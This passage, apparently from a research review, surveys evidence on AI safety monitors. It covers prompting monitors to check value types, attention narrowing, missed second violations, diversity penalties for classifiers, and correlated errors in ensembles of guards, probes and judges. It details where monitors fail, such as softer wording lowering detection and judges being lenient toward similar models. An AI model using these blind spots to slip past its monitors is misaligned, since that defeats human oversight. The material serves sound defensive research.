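Telling a monitor what to look for can greatly improve its results. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) shows this with short exchanges in which a customer asks a service for a personal detail and the assistant states a value. In half the cases, the value belongs to a different customer, which is a leak. The mistake is obvious if the assistant gives "O+" as a delivery address, but if both customers' details look equally plausible, nobody can tell a leak from a correct answer by reading the exchange.

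Xu measures performance by balanced accuracy, the average of a monitor's recall and the share of harmless inputs it passes. Guessing gives 50%. The best any monitor can do from a single transcript is

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ · TV(P₀, P₁)

Here P₀ and P₁ are the probability distributions of clean and leaking transcripts. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities P₀ and P₁ assign to the same set of transcripts. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

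To prove this, let A be the set of transcripts that the monitor passes. The monitor's recall is 1 − P₁(A), and it passes a share P₀(A) of the clean transcripts, so its balanced accuracy is ½ + ½ · (P₀(A) − P₁(A)). By definition, P₀(A) − P₁(A) cannot exceed TV.

Xu controlled TV by varying how often the leaked value had the wrong type. When the type was never wrong, nine language models scored about 50%, the best possible result. When it was always wrong, a 20-line program scored 100%, but the models averaged only 60.9% and the best one scored 70%.

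Xu then added one sentence to the prompt, asking whether the stated value was the right kind for the detail requested. On the seven models tested with and without this sentence, the average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to 100%. Where leaks were undetectable, the sentence made almost no difference (50.3% before and 49.2% after), as the bound requires. The models could evidently recognize a blood type in place of an address but did not check for it until told to. Xu does not explain the remaining 16-point gap.

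Naming the check is not enough when the evidence lies outside the transcript. For leaks of plausible values, Xu also varied what the monitor could compare the answer with:

| Evidence available | No comparison rule | With comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A second run of the same request | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's correct detail | 68.2% | 100% |

In the second row, someone ran the same request again with a different customer's data in the system, so a changed answer indicated a leak. In the top right cell, the monitor had to imagine that second run and compare the results. The imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, usually because the monitor repeated the value it had already seen. The bottom row shows that having the real result helped little unless the monitor was told to compare it. Advani's judges may have had the same difficulty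 with the task specification.

### Does a named target narrow the search?

A monitor that checks only one part of a response can miss the same harm in another part. When Xu told monitors to compare only the requested detail across two runs, they found 99.7% of leaks in that detail but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the response. Monitors told to flag any difference also flagged 75.7% of clean traffic.

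The clearest evidence that models given a narrow task leave out other findings comes from medicine. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 descriptions of radiology scans that each contained a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding. When asked for all significant findings, four models reported the second finding nearly every time. When asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the second finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report only the nodule, none of the models mentioned the second finding.

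Narrowing can be avoided. In a smaller test with 24 descriptions, GPT-5 left out the second finding in every usable response, while Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96% of cases, even when the prompt asked only about the nodule. A second model with an open-ended prompt reported every finding that GPT-4o-mini had left out, but it raised an unnecessary alert on 3 of 24 descriptions that contained no second danger.

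These models were answering a doctor's question about a nodule, so they left out the rest partly because they were following instructions. A safety monitor's prompt can name one kind of harm and still ask for any other. It is unclear whether the monitor would then treat the named harm as an example or look only for that harm. Kezendirane's broader prompt presented the two exploits as examples, and Gemini still missed the padding. But Kezendirane did not run Gemini on the padding with a prompt that named no exploits, so Gemini may have missed the padding anyway. To settle this, a researcher would have to give the same monitor the same transcripts with and without the named examples, and count how often it caught the unnamed harm.

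Giving a monitor a longer list of things to look for may not solve the problem. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that judge models find a given rule broken less often when the prompt contains all 57 rules than when it contains only that one. The comparison counts verdicts whether or not they are correct, so the lower rate could mean more misses, fewer false alarms or both.

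### Two violations in one input

People who search scans or luggage often miss a second target after finding the first. No published study seems to have tested whether a safety monitor does the same when one transcript contains two different violations. The closest experiment, in *Beyond Single Bugs* (Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), used a language model to insert one, three, five or nine kinds of security flaw into long code files, then asked other models to list them all. The table shows the share of flaws that Llama 3.3 70B found.

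| Language | 1 flaw | 3 flaws | 5 flaws | 9 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 94% | 62% | 54% | 46% |
| C++ | 82% | 44% | 37% | 45% |
| JavaScript | 93% | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Python | 51% | 40% | 51% | 59% |

In three of the languages, these rates fall steeply between one flaw and three. They would stay level if each flaw were equally easy to find regardless of what else was in the file. But the drop does not show that finding one flaw makes a model more likely to miss the next, because the model that inserted the flaws may have failed to insert all nine or made each one subtler, and the models that searched for them may tend to give short lists. The published results also appear to contain an error, since one model's figures for Python are identical to its figures for C.

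Two other results suggest that newer models do not stop at the first thing they find. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 counted one to four copies of a letter T among many Ls (Wick 2026, *Do vision-language models search like humans?*). Claude gave the exact number in 96.7% of images and GPT-5.5 in 99.3%, with no tendency to undercount. This is easier than finding two different violations, because every target looks the same. Shin's open-ended prompt is a closer parallel. The models nearly always reported the dangerous finding even though the nodule was also present.

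If a monitor only decides whether to flag a transcript, missing a second violation may not matter, because the first is enough to trigger a review. It does matter if the first is minor and the reviewer dismisses the flag without reading further, or if a developer fixes the violation the monitor described and assumes the rest of the transcript is clean.

### Long transcripts

More context does not necessarily make a monitor more accurate. *SafetyDrift* (2026) tests monitors on 72 agent transcripts, 38 of which end in a violation. Showing a judge the agent's earlier steps raised its assessment of risk overall but did not help it tell safe transcripts from unsafe ones. According to the paper, this is because the judge could detect events such as an agent opening sensitive data but could not estimate how likely they were to lead to a violation.

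The effect of length seems to vary between models. Xu embedded the requested detail in agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns and gave seven models a second run and the comparison rule. Five did as well or better on longer transcripts, but the other two scored up to 39 percentage points lower. Averaging the seven results would therefore show a gentle decline that hardly any of the models had. Even the 64-turn transcripts were short compared with those of an agent that works for hours.

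Some faults are hard to detect because they depend on messages far apart. Zhang and colleagues rate their ordering agent's monitor as moderately good at catching faults visible in one message, such as an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language, but poor at catching faults that require comparing several messages. In one conversation, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A monitor has to connect the allergy with the drinks already in the cart to recognize the danger. The monitor recorded this kind of fault as a problem with brand voice.

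## Can a diversity penalty make classifiers learn different cues?

A diversity penalty can make classifiers learn different cues, at least on image benchmarks. It usually needs extra data in which the cue sometimes appears without the intended feature, or the feature without the cue. Someone then has to work out which classifier learned the intended feature. There is very little evidence on whether the penalty works for safety monitors.

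A developer applies a diversity penalty by training several classifiers on the same labels and adding a term to the loss that is larger when they rely on the same features. Without this term, the classifiers tend to learn the same features. Teney and colleagues trained 32 networks from different random starting points on images with four features that each predicted the label perfectly, and all 32 networks used the easiest feature.

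### Penalizing aligned gradients

One way to tell whether two classifiers use the same features is to compare their input gradients. A classifier's input gradient lists how much its score would change if each coordinate of the input rose slightly, so a large entry means that the classifier is sensitive to that coordinate. In the method of Teney and colleagues, classifiers g₁, …, gₙ train together to minimize

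Σᵢ loss(gᵢ) + λ · Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₖ ∇gᵢ(hₖ) · ∇gⱼ(hₖ)

Here hₖ is the k-th training input, or a summary of it from a network that the classifiers share. The vector ∇gᵢ(hₖ) is the gradient of classifier i's highest score at hₖ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The dot product is large when two gradients point the same way and zero when they are perpendicular. The method needs no data beyond the labelled training set.

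In the earlier two-feature example, harmful training inputs are (3, 1) and harmless ones are (−3, −1), where the first number is the cue and the second is the harm. A linear classifier's gradient is its list of weights. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular and both fit the data, so the penalty can produce a pair of classifiers in which the second uses only the harm.

However, the penalty makes the classifiers different without ensuring that any of them is right. The classifiers (1, 1) and (1, −1) are also perpendicular and fit the data, with raw scores of 4 and 2 on harmful inputs. On a harmful input where the cue points to "harmless", (−3, 1), they score −2 and −4, so both miss it.

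Training more classifiers improves the odds that at least one learns a given cue. In the main experiment, from 2021, each image was a collage of a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a photograph. During training, all four parts predicted the label. For each test, the researchers randomized three parts so that only the remaining one predicted the label. The table shows the best model's accuracy on each test, where guessing gives 50%.

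| Models | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 without the penalty | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 with the penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 96 with the penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| One trained with only that part predictive | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

The penalty on large raw scores from the gradient starvation experiment left all the harder parts at about 50% here.

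Gains on more natural images were small. On photographs of activities such as climbing, taken in unfamiliar surroundings, the best of 64 models reached 67.1% accuracy with the diversity penalty and 64.9% without it. In both experiments the researchers picked the best model using the test data, so the figures are for a model that a developer without that data might not have chosen.

The method also worked badly on larger inputs when Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) tested it in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. After they doubled the collages' height and width, even 16 models found only the digit. The same happened at the original size when the models shared most of their weights. Lee and colleagues suspect that comparing gradients works poorly when inputs have many coordinates. That would be a problem for activation probes, whose inputs typically have thousands.

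### Rewarding disagreement

D-BAT, a method that Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced, compares verdicts instead of gradients. It needs a set of unlabelled inputs from a different source than the training data. A developer first trains an original model in the usual way, then trains a new model on the same labels with a penalty for agreeing with the original on the unlabelled inputs:

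loss on labelled data + α · Σ A

A = −ln( p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of harm that the original and new models give to an unlabelled input, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If the original model gives 0.98, A is 3.2 when the new model also gives 0.98 and 0.04 when it gives 0.02.

With two labels, the loss A falls below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 only when the models favour opposite verdicts. This kind of loss is less reliable when there are more labels, as in a guard that sorts harm into categories. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) points out that it can then become very small while the models still mostly agree.

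In the two-feature example, the original model has weights (1.5, 0.5). Suppose the unlabelled data contain (3, −1), a harmless input with the cue. The original model gives it a raw score of 4 and flags it. A new model with weights (a, b) then has to meet two conditions:

1. To fit the labelled data, it needs 3a + b > 0.
2. To disagree about (3, −1), it needs 3a − b < 0.

Together these give b > 3|a|. On inputs of this size the cue contributes at most 3|a| to the score and the harm contributes b, so the harm always outweighs the cue. The weights (0.2, 2) are one solution:

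| Input | Coordinates | Original model's score | New model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, cue present | (3, 1) | 5 | 2.6 |
| Harmful, cue absent | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Harmful, cue points to "harmless" | (−3, 1) | −4 | 1.4 |
| Harmless, cue points to "harmful" | (3, −1) | 4 | −1.4 |

The new model is right about all four inputs, although nobody labelled (3, −1). The original model was wrong about that input, so disagreeing with the original model gave the correct verdict.

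If the unlabelled inputs were all (3, 1), disagreement would require 3a + b < 0, which contradicts the labelled data, so the new model would learn nothing useful. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that D-BAT finds the alternative feature in a similar setting with two yes-or-no features, assuming the unlabelled inputs combine the features in ways the training data do not.

A model can also satisfy the penalty by using an irrelevant feature. Suppose the unlabelled inputs come from a new chat product, and a third coordinate is 1 for those inputs and 0 for the training data. The input (3, −1) then becomes (3, −1, 1). A model with weights (1.5, 0.5, −10) gives every training input the same score as the original model, but gives this unlabelled input 4 − 10 = −6. It disagrees with the original as required, but still relies on the cue as heavily.

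Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which applies whenever telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning a different feature. It is likely to affect monitors because Fomin found that a classifier can usually identify which dataset a prompt came from using a language model's activations.

For a linear model, unlabelled data with conflicts in both directions remove this escape. Suppose they also include (−3, 1, 1), a harmful input that the original passes. With c as the weight on the third coordinate, the new model needs

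3a − b + c < 0 and −3a + b + c > 0

so b > 3a + |c|. Combined with the labelled data, this again gives b > 3|a|, whatever c is. A deeper network could still get around the penalty by reversing the original's verdict whenever the third coordinate is 1.

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT only on images. For the joined images in the table, both halves predict the label in the training data, and the test measures whether the model can use the harder half. The tumour images come from several hospitals, and the test images come from a hospital absent from training.

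| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled images like the test images | D-BAT, other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit joined to clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit joined to a car or truck | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tumours | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

Most of the gain on the cars and trucks disappeared when the unlabelled photographs showed other things, such as frogs and cats. D-BAT made almost no difference to a single model's accuracy on pictures of household objects, where the training data wasn't designed to have one dominant cue.

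### Making verdicts independent

Two classifiers can disagree about everything and still use the same feature, if one always gives the opposite verdict to the other. Lee and colleagues designed their own method, DivDis, to rule this out. It trains one network with several heads, which are small classifiers that share the rest of the network, and makes the heads' verdicts on unlabelled data as close to statistically independent as possible. For each pair of heads, the penalty is the mutual information

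MI = Σ p(u, v) · ln( p(u, v) / (p(u) · p(v)) )

where the sum runs over every pair of verdicts u and v. The term p(u, v) is how often the two heads give those verdicts together, and p(u) and p(v) are how often each gives its verdict overall. If both heads flag half of the inputs, MI is 0.69 when they always agree and also 0.69 when they always disagree. It is zero when knowing one head's verdict says nothing about the other's.

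A head that flagged nothing would also have zero mutual information with any other head, so Lee and colleagues add an optional term that keeps the share of inputs each head flags close to an expected value.

Suppose the unlabelled data contain equal numbers of (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). One head uses the cue and flags (3, 1) and (3, −1), while another uses the harm and flags (3, 1) and (−3, 1). They agree on half of the inputs, so their mutual information is zero and DivDis can find both. D-BAT's penalty would be lower for a new model that disagreed with the original on all four inputs, including the two that the original got right, than for one that used the harm.

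After training, a person labels a few of the inputs on which the heads disagree most, and the developer keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels in most experiments. Their main test used pictures of land birds and waterbirds in which every training waterbird appeared against water and every land bird against land. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background:

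| Method | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 33.4% |
| Plain ensemble of two | 34.8% |
| Plain ensemble, member chosen with labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

The fourth row shows that a few labels do little good when no member of the ensemble has learned about the birds.

Lee and colleagues also ran one experiment on text, the closest of these tests to a text guard that relies on keywords. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never" and "nobody", and the researchers removed the training examples that broke this pattern. The unlabelled sentences still included exceptions, on which the heads could make different predictions. On the worst combination of label and negation, ordinary training reached 22.8% accuracy and DivDis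 reached 71.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

The gains were smaller when the cue arose naturally. Chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung often show the drain used to treat it, so a classifier can learn to look for the drain. On patients without a drain, DivDis raised AUROC only from 0.717 to 0.737.

When the training data contain some exceptions to the cue, a method that uses them can do better. One such method, JTT, trains a model and then retrains it with extra weight on the examples it got wrong. On photographs where a person's gender was a cue for hair colour, JTT reached 81.1% accuracy on the worst combination of gender and hair colour, and DivDis reached 55.0%. But the researchers had used labels for both gender and hair colour to choose JTT's settings. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, JTT fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

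### Finding suitable unlabelled data

D-BAT and DivDis each work best on a different mixture of unlabelled data. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, varied how often the cue agreed with the correct label in unlabelled images of joined digits and photographs. D-BAT did best when they never agreed, and DivDis when they agreed half the time. With other mixtures, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points, and changing the penalty's strength or the number of models did not recover the lost accuracy. As agreement approached 100%, the accuracy of both methods fell to chance.

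Ordinary traffic is close to that worst case for a monitor. In the earlier example, a word appears in 60 of 100 harmful inputs and 80 of 10,000 harmless ones. The word and the harm are both present in 60 inputs and both absent from 9,920, so the word correctly indicates whether an input is harmful in 9,980 of 10,100 cases, or 98.8%. To use either method, a developer would need data with a much higher proportion of inputs where the word and the harm don't match, which is difficult to find without some idea of what the cue is.

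Developers who can find such inputs and label them may not need a diversity penalty. If they add (3, −1) to the training data with the label "harmless", an ordinary classifier has to satisfy 3a − b < 0. This is the same condition that D-BAT imposed and gives the same result, b > 3|a|, but the developers train only one model and don't have to choose between several. The penalty is most useful when conflicting inputs are easy to collect but expensive to label.

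Another option is to generate images that combine the features in new ways. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, trained image generators on data in which the features always coincided. At an intermediate stage of training, the generators produced new combinations, such as a shape in a colour it never had in the data. Earlier images did not look enough like the data, and later images mostly repeated familiar combinations.

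The researchers then used these images to train ensembles of 100 models with five diversity penalties. Most models kept using the shortcut. The table shows the share that relied mainly on another feature under the most successful penalty for each dataset. Without a penalty, the share was zero.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Generated images | Real images with new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | Colour | 11% | 16% |
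| Faces (UTKFace) | Ethnicity | 23% | 38% |
| Faces (CelebA) | Pale skin | 9% | 14% |

A small share of useful models may be enough if someone can find them, but the penalties also lowered accuracy on ordinary data. With the generated images and the penalties that moved the most models off the shortcut, average accuracy fell from 100% to about 78% on the shapes and from 86% to 65% on CelebA.

*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) adapts D-BAT to work without a separate unlabelled set. This makes it easier to apply, but the ordinary training data must contain enough ambiguous examples for the models to disagree about.

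### The pretrained model and the number of classifiers

The choice of pretrained model can matter as much as the penalty. Benoit and colleagues ran D-BAT and DivDis with a range of image networks and found that using the second-best network instead of the best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. No network was best on both of their datasets, and the one with the highest accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, did badly on both.

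The best network also depended on the unlabelled data. With one unlabelled set, D-BAT reached 89.2% using a simple fully connected network and 56.7% using ResNet-18, a standard image network. With another unlabelled set and the same labelled training data, the simple network reached 55.4% and ResNet-18 reached 77.0%.

If the developer trains only the classifier and leaves the pretrained model fixed, as with an activation probe, no penalty on the classifiers can recover a feature the model has already discarded. Pagliardini and colleagues make this criticism of the gradient penalty. Schwarz's probes showed that information about harm can survive in the model, so classifiers trained with a penalty may still be able to use it.

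Training more classifiers does not reliably compensate for a poor choice of model or data. On the bird pictures, D-BAT's best classifier was 57.1% accurate on the worst combination whether Benoit and colleagues trained two classifiers or five. DivDis did not improve with five heads instead of two, and it got worse with as many as 64. On Teney's collages, however, the best models kept improving as the number of models rose to 96.

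Benoit and colleagues give a mathematical reason not to expect much from diversity alone. A flexible network can fit the training data and still label the unlabelled inputs in any way. Twenty unlabelled inputs allow 2²⁰ sets of verdicts, more than a million, and a collection of monitors can be very diverse without containing a good one. Suppose two unlabelled prompts are both harmful. One monitor flags only the first prompt, another flags only the second and a third flags neither. Each pair of monitors disagrees on at least half of the prompts, yet no monitor gets more than half right. Diversity helps only if the network already tends to learn useful features once the easiest one is unavailable.

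### Choosing among the classifiers

All the classifiers fit the training data, so a test set from the same source cannot show which one to use. Benoit and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that someone always picks the best classifier, as Teney and colleagues do in their main results.

A person can sometimes choose between the classifiers by looking at what each one responds to. In the digit-and-photograph images, saliency maps showed one DivDis head responding to the digit and the other to the photograph. This is harder with monitors, because harm doesn't occupy a separate region of a prompt and saliency maps are weak evidence of what causes a verdict.

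Labelling a few inputs is more direct. Lee and colleagues prove that if the best of N heads has an error rate at least Δ lower than any other, then

m = 2 · ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

randomly chosen labels are enough to identify it with probability at least 1 − δ. With two heads, a 30-point gap in error rate and 95% confidence, m is 98.

The gap between two monitors' error rates is likely to be tiny because harm is rare. Suppose the traffic contains 10,000 harmless inputs and 100 harmful ones. Two monitors raise the same false alarms, but one catches 40 harmful inputs and the other catches those plus 40 more. Their error rates differ by 40/10,100, or about 0.4 percentage points, so the formula gives a cautious upper limit of roughly 560,000 labels. Labelling inputs at random would be wasteful, because the two monitors disagree on only 40 of them and a person who labels a few of those can tell which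 monitor is better.

Combining all the classifiers avoids the choice, but can dilute the good ones. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, studied reward models, which score a chat model's answers during training. They attached 100 heads to a reward model with 2 billion parameters and kept the heads different by adding a fixed random network to each one's output, without a diversity penalty. A few labelled examples then determined how much weight each head received, with

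weight of head k ∝ e^(−errors of head k)

so a head with three fewer errors than another gets about 20 times the weight. The table shows accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

| Version | Accuracy on safety questions |
|---|---|
| Original reward model | 92.2% |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 87.4% |
| 100 heads, weights from 10 labels per dataset | 92.4% |
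| 100 heads, best possible weights | 96.7% |

The last row uses the test answers to set the weights, so no developer could achieve its result. It shows that the heads differed in useful ways, but setting the weights with ten labels only matched the original model. On CivilComments, a dataset of toxic online comments, reweighting did not improve on equal weights. The researchers suggest that no combination of the heads fitted the new comments well.

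### Evidence from monitors

Nearly all the evidence for diversity penalties comes from images. The gradient penalty and D-BAT experiments used only images, the DivDis experiments included one text task, and the main tests of the methods' limits also used images. None of these experiments trained a classifier to detect harm from an AI system.

A few studies come closer, but none tests whether a penalty makes a monitor catch harm that lacks the usual cue. For a linear probe, penalizing similar weights is much like penalizing aligned gradients. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) reports that probes trained on Llama 3 8B with a penalty for similar weights still had fairly similar weights, with cosine similarities of 0.6 to 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular). It also reports no significant improvement from using 128 probes instead of 16.

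Cui, Huang and Abeynayake (2026), in *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision*, used a diversity term on four datasets of abusive or offensive language. The term could encourage or discourage disagreement, and they chose its direction using validation data. The resulting ensembles reflected disagreements between human annotators much better than the alternatives did. But the researchers trained the individual classifiers beforehand and left them fixed, so the term changed only each classifier's weight in the ensemble and could not make any of them learn a new cue.

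Reward model ensembles give another reason for caution, because their members can share some errors even when they start from separately pretrained models (*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, 2026).

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) offers a more suitable test. It concerns AI systems that make measurements look good without achieving the intended result. The trusted examples contain no tampering, so good measurements always coincide with good results, much as the cue coincides with harm in the two-feature example. A larger, untrusted set includes some tampering, which provides the conflicts that D-BAT and DivDis need.

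It would also test how well a developer can choose between the classifiers. The benchmark's designers want methods that work even when tampering can fool a human reviewer. If the reviewer is fooled, the few labels DivDis uses to choose a classifier could be wrong, and the developer might keep the one that relies on the measurements.

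## Does a group of monitors catch what one monitor misses?

At the same false positive rate as a single monitor, a group of monitors usually catches little that its best member misses. Text guards and activation probes are weak on the same indirectly worded requests, and language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. The most promising result so far comes from pairing a language model with a list of fixed rules.

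### Combination rules

A group can consist of existing monitors, unlike an ensemble trained to disagree. The simplest way to combine them is to flag an input if any monitor flags it. This never lowers recall, but it can add false alarms. Two monitors that each flag 1% of harmless inputs will together flag between 1% (if their false alarms always coincide) and 2% (if they never do). Ten such monitors could flag up to 10%.

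Another option is to average the monitors' scores and flag inputs with a high average. Two moderately high scores can together trigger a flag, but a low score from one monitor can offset a high score from another.

A developer can also route each input to a specialist monitor, such as a probe trained on one kind of deception. Only one monitor then checks each input, so false alarms don't accumulate across monitors, but the router has to choose the right one. Suppose a specialist catches 80% of harmful inputs in its own area and 30% of those outside it, while a general monitor catches 60% of all harmful inputs. Routing catches more than the general monitor only if the router picks the right specialist for more than 60% of harmful inputs.

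A fair comparison gives each option the same false positive rate, since otherwise a group can look better just because it flags more. When a pair flags whenever either monitor does, the developer has to raise the monitors' thresholds to bring the pair's false positive rate back down to 1%, and each monitor then misses more harm.

### The arithmetic of shared misses

How much a second monitor adds depends on whether it misses the same inputs as the first. If the monitors miss shares m₁ and m₂ of harmful inputs, the share that both miss is

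P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ · √( m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂) )

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use this identity to explain when stacking safeguards pays off. If each monitor misses half of the harm and their errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the pair misses 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. If ρ is 0.6, it misses 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 40%.

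These figures leave out the extra false alarms. Suppose each monitor has an FPR of 1% and their false alarms never coincide. To hold the pair to 1%, the developer halves each monitor's FPR to 0.5%. If that raises each monitor's miss rate from 50% to 60%, the pair does much worse:

| Correlation of misses | Pair's misses, each monitor at 1% FPR | Pair's misses, whole pair at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
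| 0 | 25% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 60% |

With a correlation of 0.6, the pair misses slightly more than either monitor would alone at the same false positive rate. Unlike correlated misses, correlated false alarms help the pair, because the developer barely has to change the thresholds if both monitors raise false alarms on the same inputs.

Testing each monitor separately may not reveal how the group will behave. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around a chat model. They estimated from each safeguard's individual results that the full stack would wrongly refuse 60% of the harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%.

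### Pairs of guards and probes

Karne tested all 21 pairs of seven monitors: four text guards, two activation probes and Latent Guard. The test used the 344 requests that Gemma answers only in softer wording. The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of them at a 1% FPR. The table shows how many several of the pairs missed. The average uses ranks because the monitors' raw scores are on different scales.

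| Pair | Flag if either, each monitor at 1% FPR | Flag if either, pair at 1% FPR | Same, if misses were independent | Average rank, pair at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard | 108 | 163 | 149 | 133 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard and Latent Guard | 118 | 190 | 192 | 211 |
| WildGuard and Qwen3Guard | 166 | 203 | 180 | 181 |
| Llama Guard 3 and gpt-oss-safeguard | 144 | 216 | 216 | 305 |
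| Linear probe and attention probe | 231 | 276 | 261 | 232 |

Nearly all of the apparent gain from stacking monitors in the first column came from flagging more prompts. The best pair missed only 108 requests, but it flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed only 116 at that false-positive rate.

Each pair of monitors flagged a request if either monitor did. At the same 1% false positive rate, no pair missed fewer requests than the best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard. The best pair missed 163 requests (95% confidence interval 145 to 180), so it may be about as good as gpt-oss-safeguard alone. All seven monitors together missed 184.

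Averaging beat the single monitor for only one of the 21 pairs, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard. Since Karne tried every pair on the same requests, that result may be partly luck. Averaging also hurt every pair that included Llama Guard 3, because Llama Guard 3 ranked harmful requests low, which cancelled out the stronger monitor's alarms.

In this test, the higher thresholds hurt the pairs more than correlated errors did. In 15 of the 21 pairs, both monitors missed the same requests more often than would be expected if their errors were independent, but the excess was never more than 23 requests. Even with independent errors, the best pair would have missed 149 requests, only four fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard alone.

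The correlation would probably look larger on a mix of blunt and softly worded requests, because the monitors' misses would cluster on the softly worded ones. Here, all the requests are softly worded, so the shared weakness appears as a high miss rate for each monitor.

Combining text guards with activation-based monitors didn't help either, although they work from different inputs. Karne measured how strongly each model's activations indicated harm. When the wording of the 344 requests softened, this measure fell by 3.8 standard deviations in Gemma, the model that the probes monitor, and by 2.1 in Qwen3Guard, a text guard (the standard deviations are those of the same measure on ordinary chat). Softer wording can therefore make both a probe and a text guard miss a request.

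### Correlated errors between language models

Many monitors are language models, and using models from different companies may not prevent them from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

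Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after accounting for company and architecture. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would cause good models to be marked wrong for giving the same correct answers.

These percentages don't carry over directly to a monitor that gives a yes or no, because two wrong verdicts on the same input always match. For such monitors, the question is how often they are wrong on the same inputs. One answer is a measure called error consistency:

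κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two monitors that are each right 90% of the time agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of inputs. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended this measure to multiple-choice questions and to models that give probabilities. They compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. If monitors follow the same pattern, combining different monitors will help less as the monitors become more accurate.

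A model can also be too lenient when it judges a similar model. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). This leniency is a reason not to use a close relative of an agent as its only transcript monitor, though the experiment tested factual answers, not misbehaviour.

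One way to express the cost of correlated errors is to ask how many independent votes a panel is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ̄)

where k is the number of judges and ρ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes. By this formula, adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 1 / 0.391 ≈ 2.6.

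The majority vote of a panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost because the judges' errors were correlated.

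The correct answer in these tests was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the judges' shared errors may be defensible readings. But the panel was also worth about two votes on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports 3.5 votes for ten other judges on that benchmark. It also finds that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed does not eliminate the shared errors.

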